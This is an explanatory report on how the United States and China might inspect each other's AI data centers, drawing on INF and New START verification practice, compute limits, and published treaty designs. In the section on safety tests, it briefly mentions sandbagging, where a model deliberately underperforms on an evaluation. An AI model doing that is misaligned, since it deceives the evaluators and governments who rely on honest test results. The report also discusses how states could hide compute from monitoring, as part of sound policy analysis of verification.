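# Reciprocal US–China Inspection of AI Data Centers on the Model of the INF and New START Treaties

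## The two missile treaties and the US–China question

Under reciprocal inspection of AI data centers, the United States and China would let each other's officials visit the sites where companies in both countries train their most capable AI systems, to check that both sides keep to an agreed limit. No such arrangement exists. The best-developed precedents for two rivals inspecting each other are two nuclear arms control treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) of 2010. Under both, American inspectors visited Soviet or Russian missile sites, their counterparts visited American ones, and the same rules bound each side.

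China was not a party to either treaty, and inspecting a data center is very different from inspecting a missile base. Some treaty procedures might carry over almost unchanged, and others might not work at all.

### Why states want to check each other

Verification means finding out whether another state is keeping an agreement, as distinct from enforcement, which is the response to a breach. A state can do some verification without the other's permission and without entering its territory, using satellites, sensors and other remote collection of its own, known in arms control as national technical means. On-site inspection requires permission, and one party's inspectors visit the other's facility under rules that both accepted in advance.

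States accept inspections because restraint is mostly worth having when it is mutual. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing used to train any one AI model. Each might prefer most to exceed the cap while the other obeys it, then for both to obey, then for neither to obey, and last to obey alone. If they can't check on each other, each does better by ignoring the cap whatever the other does. Both therefore ignore it and end up worse off than if both had obeyed, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

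A chance of getting caught makes cheating less attractive. Let g be what a state gains by cheating undetected, compared with both sides obeying, and let c be what it loses if the other side finds out and drops the cap too. If the probability of detection is p, the average gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pc. That is negative only when p is greater than g/(g + c). If g is three times c, inspectors need a better than three-in-four chance of catching a cheater to make the average gain negative.

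This toy model shows that detection doesn't have to be certain, and for most weapons it never was. But the more decisive a state thinks a secret lead would be, the larger g becomes and the closer to certain detection has to be. Someone who thinks a few months' lead in AI could settle the contest should therefore demand far more of an inspection regime than someone who thinks rivals would soon catch up. Inspectors also have to find a breach early, because a cheater that already has its advantage loses very little when it is caught.

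### What satellite images leave out

Missiles are fairly easy to check remotely because silos stay in place and submarines and bombers return to known bases. INF also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, which include satellites, and from concealment that would impede them. But satellites could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so negotiators who wanted to limit warheads had to provide for on-site inspections.

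Satellites can show much less about AI than about missiles. Companies train their largest models on training clusters, which are large sets of linked accelerators (chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H200). A satellite can easily find a big cluster because the building, cooling plant and power connection are in plain view. It can't show the workload, meaning the computation that the cluster is running. The same accelerators may train a new model one week and answer users' requests the next, with little change visible from overhead. The product of the training is just as hard to spot. It consists of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Weights can leave on a few storage drives or over a cable, without the railcar or truck that carries a missile out of its factory.

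Spies and hackers might learn more than satellites do, but a government that catches a violation that way often can't show its evidence without exposing its source. That makes espionage a poor basis for an agreement that both sides have to trust. An AI agreement would therefore probably have to rely on inspectors on the ground more than the missile treaties ever did.

### What INF and New START limited

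In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The deployment frightened Western Europeans and led to the INF Treaty. In 1979 NATO decided to negotiate and, if that failed, to deploy 572 American missiles in response. Talks opened in October 1981 and collapsed in November 1983, when the first of those missiles arrived and the Soviet negotiators walked out. The talks resumed in 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

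The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers, and never to build more. Missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometers had to be destroyed within three years, and shorter-range ones within 18 months. Neither side could have any of these missiles after the deadlines, which simplified inspection because even one was a violation.

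It was hard to decide which missiles the INF Treaty should cover near its 500-kilometer lower limit. According to the Soviets, the SS-23 had never flown that far in a test and was included only because the Americans insisted. The treaty avoided the problem by listing the existing missiles it covered by name, separately from its definition by range.

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own.

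New START covered the long-range weapons that INF did not. The United States and Russia signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and, after a five-year extension, expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the treaty's three ceilings: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A ceiling is more work to check than a ban. Finding a missile does not prove a violation, because each side may have hundreds, so inspectors have to count them and the parties have to agree on how to count.

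The negotiators sometimes fitted the counting rule to what inspectors could see. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but neither country normally keeps them on board, so an inspector visiting an air base would find none to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, an arbitrary number that both sides could check. Anyone drafting a limit on AI training is likely to face a similar trade between accuracy and ease of verification.

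### Three instruments

INF added three ways of checking to satellite monitoring. The first was a regular exchange of agreed data on what each side had and where. Each party listed its missiles, launchers and sites in a memorandum attached to the treaty, then reported changes through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that passed official notices between the two capitals. Inspectors made early visits to confirm the lists.

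Resident monitoring was the most intrusive arrangement of the three. Each side stationed inspectors outside one plant on the other's territory to make sure that no banned missile came out. The plants were at Votkinsk in Russia, which had assembled the SS-20, and at Magna, Utah, which had produced the Pershing II.

The third instrument was the short-notice visit to a listed site. INF allowed each side 20 a year at first, falling in steps to 10. These rights ran for 13 years and ended on 31 May 2001, so for the treaty's last 18 years the two sides relied on satellites and other remote means. NTI dates the American complaints about Russian violations to that later period. Inspections of listed sites might not have settled the dispute, since a state can hide a new missile at an unlisted site.

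New START kept the data exchange and the short-notice visits, with 18 allowed a year, but dropped the resident monitors. Instead, Russia had to give the United States 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left Votkinsk, and report when it reached its destination. Every missile and bomber also carried its own identifying mark. The Arms Control Association explains that the notice was meant to help satellites follow the missile, and that the system was designed to be cheaper and simpler than the one in START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

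### Where US–China talks stand

AI diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is recent and has so far produced talks, a warning channel and some broad pledges about military use. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held a first session within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

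Xi's state visit to Washington that same week ended with two commitments on AI: a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The two governments also describe the subject of their talks differently. Washington announced that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the same deal, refers only to artificial intelligence. Such ambiguity may be harmless in a communiqué, but a treaty with inspections would need more precise terms. The INF negotiators had to argue over how far one particular missile could fly.

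Of everything agreed in 2026, the incident channel looks most like a treaty mechanism, since INF also depended on a standing line for official notices. But the resemblance is limited. INF specified which events each side had to report, and inspectors could check many of the reports on site. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

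US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of this work on the American side, said before the next summit that the two governments would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be useful but would fall short of verification, because each government would still have to take the other's word for what was running in its data centers.

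Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

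One substantive pledge did emerge the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge would also be very hard to check, because information about whether an officer approved a strike is held deep inside a military command system.

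It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. No report of it had appeared in the English-language press by early December.

Neither government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's data centers, and the wording they published in September on the dialogue and the channel does not mention verification. The detailed designs for AI verification come from researchers outside the two governments.

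American officials say they object to global control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Read literally, this does not rule out a treaty modeled on INF and New START, which created no world body, gave no third country a say, and had each superpower send its own inspectors. But Trump's complaint about rules that stifle AI would apply equally to a limit agreed between two countries.

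The deeper obstacle may be that Washington doesn't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Verification helps two states that would both rather hold back together than race. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models and said he thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. A government that expects to win the race has little reason to trade its lead for a limit, however good the inspections are. Xi's calls for coordination are also weak evidence that China would accept inspection, since a state can favor shared rules and still refuse foreign inspectors.

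These positions can change. The INF talks seemed to have failed at the end of 1983, but four years later the two sides had agreed to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have to settle tariffs and the trade truce.

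## Choosing a limit on AI training that inspectors can check

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a limit on AI, they would first have to decide what to limit. Missile negotiators had an easy object to work with. A ballistic missile is roughly as long as a truck trailer and is built slowly, in one of a few known factories. The two sides recorded the length and diameter of each type, so inspectors with measuring tapes could tell a banned missile from a permitted one. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), INF inspectors at the factory gates could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles, but only those large enough to carry a relevant missile.

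Negotiators sometimes narrowed an agreement when compliance was too hard to check. War on the Rocks notes that talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed, and that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive verification.

A US–China agreement could cap the number of accelerators each side has, cap the computation in any one training run, ban certain workloads, or require safety tests before a company releases a model. The two governments could combine these, but inspectors would have to check very different things for each.

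### Counting accelerators

A cap on accelerator chips would come closest to New START's ceiling on launchers. Inspectors could walk through a data center, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the host side's list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could start doing this immediately, and could leave security cameras behind to make sure no chips left the building. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, also lists the amount of computing power among what states can verify today or in the near future.

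Some accelerators are many times faster than others, so a cap needs a common unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use the "H100-equivalent", based on Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Inspectors can easily convert a chip to this unit once they know its model, but Scher and colleagues admit that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do.

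Inspectors can count only the chips at the sites they visit, and an accelerator is small enough to carry by hand. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The cap would also restrict serving customers as much as training models. Because counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, the cap would prevent dangerous training only if it were low enough to make that training impractically slow.

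### Capping the size of a training run

Much of the research on AI agreements focuses instead on the size of a training run, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The usual measure is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the run uses:

total FLOP = accelerators × FLOP per second for each × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Some is always lost, mostly while chips wait for data. Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second (about the speed of an H100), at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

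10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it would reach that limit in about seven hours.

| Limit on one run | Time for the whole cluster to reach it | Share of the cluster's 90-day capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 0.003% |
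| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 32% |

A limit in FLOP therefore restricts an activity, like a cap on how many miles a truck may drive. Under INF, the presence of a banned missile was itself a violation, but the presence of a cluster that can exceed a FLOP limit within hours doesn't prove one, because its owner may be using it entirely for permitted work. Surprise visits wouldn't help much either, because a seven-hour run could start and finish while the inspectors were travelling.

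Inspectors would instead need a reliable record of everything the cluster had done since the last check. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator logs what its chips do, inspectors confirm the log is accurate, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

A low limit would require an almost complete log. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of this cluster's capacity over 90 days. Over a full year, a cheater could reach the same total with about 80 of the 100,000 accelerators, enough to fill only ten standard eight-chip servers. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the cheater would have to divert nearly 8,000 accelerators for the year, so inspectors could tolerate much larger gaps in the log. A treaty that relied on counting accelerators alone would have to keep every cluster below about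 8,000 accelerators of this speed to make a 10^26 FLOP run take at least a year.

A high limit becomes less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years. Negotiators who wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make it harder to check. The draft treaty partly addresses this by restricting research into better training methods, but that restriction is hard to inspect because research can't easily be counted.

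The parties would also have to agree on how to count operations. Chips run faster in less precise number formats, so a company could change its FLOP total by switching formats. The draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

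### Banning particular workloads

An agreement could forbid certain uses of clusters, such as training new models, without limiting their size. Companies could still serve their existing models. But an inspector would see the same racks whether a cluster was training models or serving them. Power use and network traffic offer some clues, but Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a workload from power readings will be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. The United Nations brief is more optimistic and lists the division of computing power between training and serving users as something states can verify now or soon. It seems doubtful that they could do so when a government is determined to cheat, though it is plausible with an honest operator.

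Inspectors could check compliance more easily if the agreement instead restricted the connections between chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a speed limit may become ineffective within a year.

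Total shutdown is the simplest workload rule, since inspectors can easily confirm that a machine is off. The draft treaty makes it the fallback, so the host must turn off a set of chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how the chips are being used.

Some proposals would limit how companies divide their computing power among different uses. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. Inspectors would then have to decide what counts as a customer, since an AI company that uses its own model to write research code is both serving a customer and doing research.

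Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that also produced the draft treaty, doubts that verifying totals and ratios would be enough. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, he expects that a state could develop AI covertly even if others verified its training FLOP or its division between training and use. He wants evidence that identifies every individual pass of data through a model. One way to get it is to record all the traffic on a cluster's network, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes. That paper does not cover how to determine which workloads are allowed or whether a state has undeclared chips.

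### Requiring safety tests

Of the four, safety tests are the closest to what the two governments already discuss. Bessent has said they will share methods for testing advanced models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such sharing one of the most valuable possible results of the talks. In China, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers rigorously test a model before release for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, so that outsiders need not take the developer's word.

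An inspector could watch a test and write down the score, but would find it much harder to establish that the tested model was the one the company was using elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the deployed model inside a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They caution that existing chips may not withstand a determined government, and that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, a problem known as sandbagging.

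Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could confirm that a model had scored below an agreed danger level, someone would still have to show that the score measured the danger the governments cared about. Missile inspectors did not have this problem, because the purpose of a missile was never in doubt.

Tests also come late, since a model that fails one already has weights that somebody can copy or steal. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

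If human inspectors are to do most of the checking, the most workable arrangement is probably for both sides to gather their large clusters at declared sites, where inspectors can count the chips, and to limit the training done there. Two of the most detailed proposals start from this idea.

### What the published designs ask of inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is the strictest. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to do so safely. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely.

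The draft's limit on cluster size supports its limit on training compute. The draft calculates that 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic pace would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the size limit could therefore do small training runs but would find a large one impractical. A government with many such clusters might make a large run feasible by linking them, so the draft also forbids networking them.

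Under this draft, any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would read the training code to check that it used only approved methods, but they could not remove data or storage devices. On the cluster of 100,000 accelerators, any run that used the whole machine for more than four minutes would need their approval. That would be a heavy workload at a busy research site, though the treaty is meant to greatly reduce the amount of research.

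An international technical body would coordinate the monitoring, but the United States and China would each have a veto over its decisions and would verify compliance in parallel, which keeps something of the INF model. The draft acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist.

The second design lets AI keep advancing at an agreed speed. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Kokotajlo, recommends a course of action called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them into licensed data centers. Each country's auditors could visit the other's data centers. Companies would keep training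 models there, under a limit on capabilities that both governments would raise at the same rate.

Under Plan A, inspectors would mostly check that monitoring devices in the data centers were in place and that nobody had tampered with them, while other auditors at the chip factories checked where new chips went. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the devices would take one or two years to develop.

The plan assumes that some chips would escape. The project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to a quote in the discussion of its follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*. A reader in the same discussion cites a central estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is before accounting for detection, according to the reply. At 40% utilization, that many chips would perform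 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and 10^26 in about two days.

So Plan A could not enforce an absolute limit on training against a hidden project of that size. It relies on the monitored projects having vastly more computing power, and the forecasters calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning because they think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. If a certain amount of computation is enough to build something catastrophic, a hidden project with that much is dangerous even if the monitored projects have a hundred times more. This may be the most important disagreement between the two designs.

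The Plan A team also chose a limit that is harder to check than necessary. The plan lets computing power grow but holds back improvements in algorithms, on the grounds that a hidden project could obtain new algorithms but not new chips. The forecaster Tom Davidson objected that this builds up "dry tinder", because both sides could quickly turn an enormous stock of chips to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that mainly limiting computing power instead would answer this concern and be easier to enforce.

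The plan's supporters call the deal trustless, meaning that neither side could cheat even if it tried. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls this a category error. Each government would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying workloads. INF also required some of this trust, so its inspectors checked the declarations in person. The objection is stronger for the devices and the classification rules, since missile inspectors needed only much simpler tools. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change.

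Baker and colleagues describe verification methods that could serve many different rules. The methods are meant to check whether declared workloads happened as described and followed the rules, and to detect undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centers. They draw on six largely independent "layers" of evidence. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence services.

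In this scheme, inspectors would mainly interview people and guard the devices. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, though how well those would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. A country could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solved a long list of problems.

The scheme covers only large projects, which the paper defines as those using thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s at 40% utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The scheme therefore suits a limit at or above that level better than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, which a few dozen chips could reach in a year or two.

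The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors and was published by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspection visits would presumably belong to the oversight approach. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can work on the same verification problem, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

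### How soon could rules on computation be verifiable?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by a team of 27 researchers, gives the most systematic estimate of which AI agreements could be verified. It rates several kinds of agreement twice, first assuming that states implement them immediately and then assuming five years of serious effort beforehand. Rules on what data centers compute got a "no" for immediate use and a "yes" after five years. Agreements to pool resources were rated verifiable already, while detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons went only from "very limited" to "limited".

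They set a demanding standard by assuming that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centers, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. They propose a neutral data center that the two sides would build and guard together, where software could check each side's records without revealing them to the other. They think the simpler monitoring hardware might take only several months of focused work, while new security features inside the chips would take years.

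Scher and colleagues, writing four months later, were more optimistic, believing that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the draft treaty keeps foreign inspectors inside the data centers continuously and requires unverifiable chips to be turned off. Scher and Thiergart had already argued that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A government could therefore have verification fairly soon if it accepted inspectors at its most advanced training clusters, but would have to wait for the hardware if it insisted on keeping them away from its secrets.

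Scher and colleagues were also optimistic in their draft because they thought the models of 2025 weren't capable enough to speed up dangerous research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about what finished models were doing. That assumption has held up poorly. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. If finished models can do AI research, a treaty has to cover their use as well, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify.

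More recent estimates of how long the technology will take are shorter than five years, but they describe plans rather than working systems. Plan A's estimate of one or two years is the most specific, but Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't yet exist. Cankaya aims for equipment that states could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. He presents the whole system as a working draft for experts to criticize. Sixteen months after Harack's team, Shih and colleagues still found that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

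There is still little reason to replace the five-year estimate with a firm date. Harack and colleagues made the estimate conditional on serious effort, and warned that computation will remain largely unverifiable unless governments make that effort. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

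## Declaring data centers and confirming the declaration

Whatever the two governments agreed to limit, their inspectors would need a list of places to visit and a way to check whether the list was correct and complete.

### What each side listed under INF

The INF Treaty's Memorandum of Understanding gives each side's data as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. For each missile base, it lists coordinates and the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment. The entry for the SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, lists nine missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters and nine launcher garages, but no transporter vehicles or training missiles. The zeros were useful too, because finding a single training missile at Postavy would have shown the entry was wrong.

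Each side appended diagrams of its sites, with their boundaries, and photographs of its missiles and launchers. It also gave the weapons' dimensions and weights. An SS-20, for example, was 16.49 meters long and weighed 42.7 metric tons in its canister. Inspectors could look inside any structure, vehicle or covered object big enough to hold a listed item, so they needed these measurements to know what they could search.

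By signing, Washington and Moscow each accepted the categories of data but took responsibility only for their own figures.

The treaty also allowed missiles only at the listed places or in transit between them. A transit could last at most 25 days, and neither side could add new bases. A photograph of an SS-20 anywhere else would have been evidence of a violation, regardless of why it was there.

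### Sixty days of baseline inspections

Both sides updated their figures to 1 June 1988, the day the treaty entered into force, and inspectors had from 1 July to 29 August to check them. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites and the United States declared 2,332 items at 31.

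Other accounts give different numbers of sites. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones. Lajoie, the agency's first director, counts 133 "inspectable activities" at 117 Soviet locations in *The INF Treaty*, which suggests that some locations were counted more than once. An AI agreement would have to settle whether a campus where two companies run four buildings counts as one site or several.

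American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. The exception was the Votkinsk missile plant, where resident monitors began work that July. Soviet teams made 31 inspections. Together, the inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two sides had declared. The difference doesn't necessarily mean anything was missing, because the Soviets had begun destroying missiles on 22 July and other items may have been in transit.

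The teams also checked the technical data. On each side, one team measured a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type. Later inspectors used those measurements as their standard. Lajoie recalls that the Soviets at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became unstable outside. They eventually gave in, separated its two stages and let the Americans measure and weigh each one with American instruments.

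The discrepancies on public record mostly date from before the inspectors arrived. Between the signing and the updated lists, the Soviet missile total rose from 1,836 to 1,846 and the American total fell from 859 to 846, according to Richter. The two governments also corrected errors in the site diagrams in May 1988. Harahan's chapter on the baseline inspections lists no discrepancies the teams found. If inspectors and their hosts couldn't resolve a question during a visit, it went into the inspection report with a photograph, and the governments then decided whether it amounted to a violation.

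So the baseline inspections gave good evidence about what was at the listed sites, but they could not show that the lists were complete. American estimates of Soviet missiles were too rough to be much help in checking this. *The Washington Summit*, in the Los Angeles Times, estimated 110 to 120 SS-12 missiles, while the Soviet declaration listed 506 in four storage depots alone. The newspaper may have counted only deployed missiles, but analysts who could miss hundreds of missiles in storage would be unlikely to notice if a declaration left out a few dozen.

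### The missiles that were not on the list

The Soviet declaration left out a few dozen missiles. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had given 72 SS-23 missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, 24 to each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The United States learned of them only in 1990, after the communist governments in East Germany and Czechoslovakia had fallen. Washington asked Moscow about them after an East German news report mentioned such missiles, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

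The Soviets had declared 239 SS-23s by the time the treaty entered into force, so the 72 were almost a quarter of the known total. Moscow denied any violation, because it had transferred the missiles before signing and the three recipients were not parties to the treaty. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith.

Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee and a critic of arms control, argued in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that on-site inspection would make up for only a little of what American intelligence was losing as weapons became smaller and more mobile. The Pentagon had estimated in 1988 that there were "over 75" SS-23s. Hyde said Americans would have been "totally in the dark" without the revolutions in Eastern Europe.

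Hyde was right that the inspections could not have found these missiles, since inspectors visited only listed sites. But the affair also exposed a gap in the drafting of INF, which required each side to declare only what it possessed on a certain date, not what it had given away earlier. Accelerators are much easier to sell or ship abroad than missiles, so a US–China agreement could require each side to declare every large transfer in the two or three years before signing, including chips it had moved to data centers in third countries.

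### How New START kept its lists current

The INF lists got shorter as the two sides destroyed their missiles. New START let them keep hundreds of missiles and move, repair and replace them, so its lists had to be updated constantly. The two sides exchanged site diagrams within 45 days of signing and a full set of figures within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American guide prepared for the Senate. They then updated all the figures every six months.

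Notifications covered what happened in between. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo changed from "deployed" to "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to report the change. The 48-hour warning before a solid-fueled missile left its factory was also a notification. By the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, about six a day.

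The treaty also specified when each new weapon began to count. A missile counted once it left the factory, and a silo counted once its door first closed. Accelerators would need a similar rule. Each chip could start to count when it leaves the plant that packages it with its memory, before anyone can install it in a server.

Each missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, a production number that its owner never reused. Inspectors could therefore check which missiles they were looking at as well as how many.

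Suppose a base lists ten missiles, numbered 1 to 10, in the March update. In May the host side reports that number 4 has gone to a repair plant. Inspectors who visit in June should find

missiles present = missiles at the last update + arrivals − departures = 10 + 0 − 1 = 9

and none of the nine should be number 4. If they find ten, either number 4 never left or the host has an extra missile. If they find a number 11, the host has a missile missing from the database. A visit to the repair plant should turn up number 4, and satellites may have seen it travel.

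Each false entry thus creates a risk of being caught somewhere else. A host that wants to keep a secret missile has to keep it away from every declared base, or give it another missile's number and hope that inspectors never see both. But the method does not cover missiles that never pass through a declared site, such as the SS-23s that were in Eastern Europe.

### A declaration for one training cluster

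The table shows a sample declaration for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The figures are invented but realistic for a site of this size.

| Entry | Illustrative declaration | What outsiders could learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and site diagram | Coordinates, boundary, and a plan of the computer halls, substation, cooling plant and loading docks | The outside of the site, but not the layout of the halls |
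| Operator | The company running the site, the owner of the chips, and any large tenant | Often the operator, less often the owner or tenants |
| Accelerators | 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, with the serial number and rack of each chip | A rough total. Only the host and its suppliers have the serial numbers |
| Spares | 2,000 chips in a locked store | Almost nothing |
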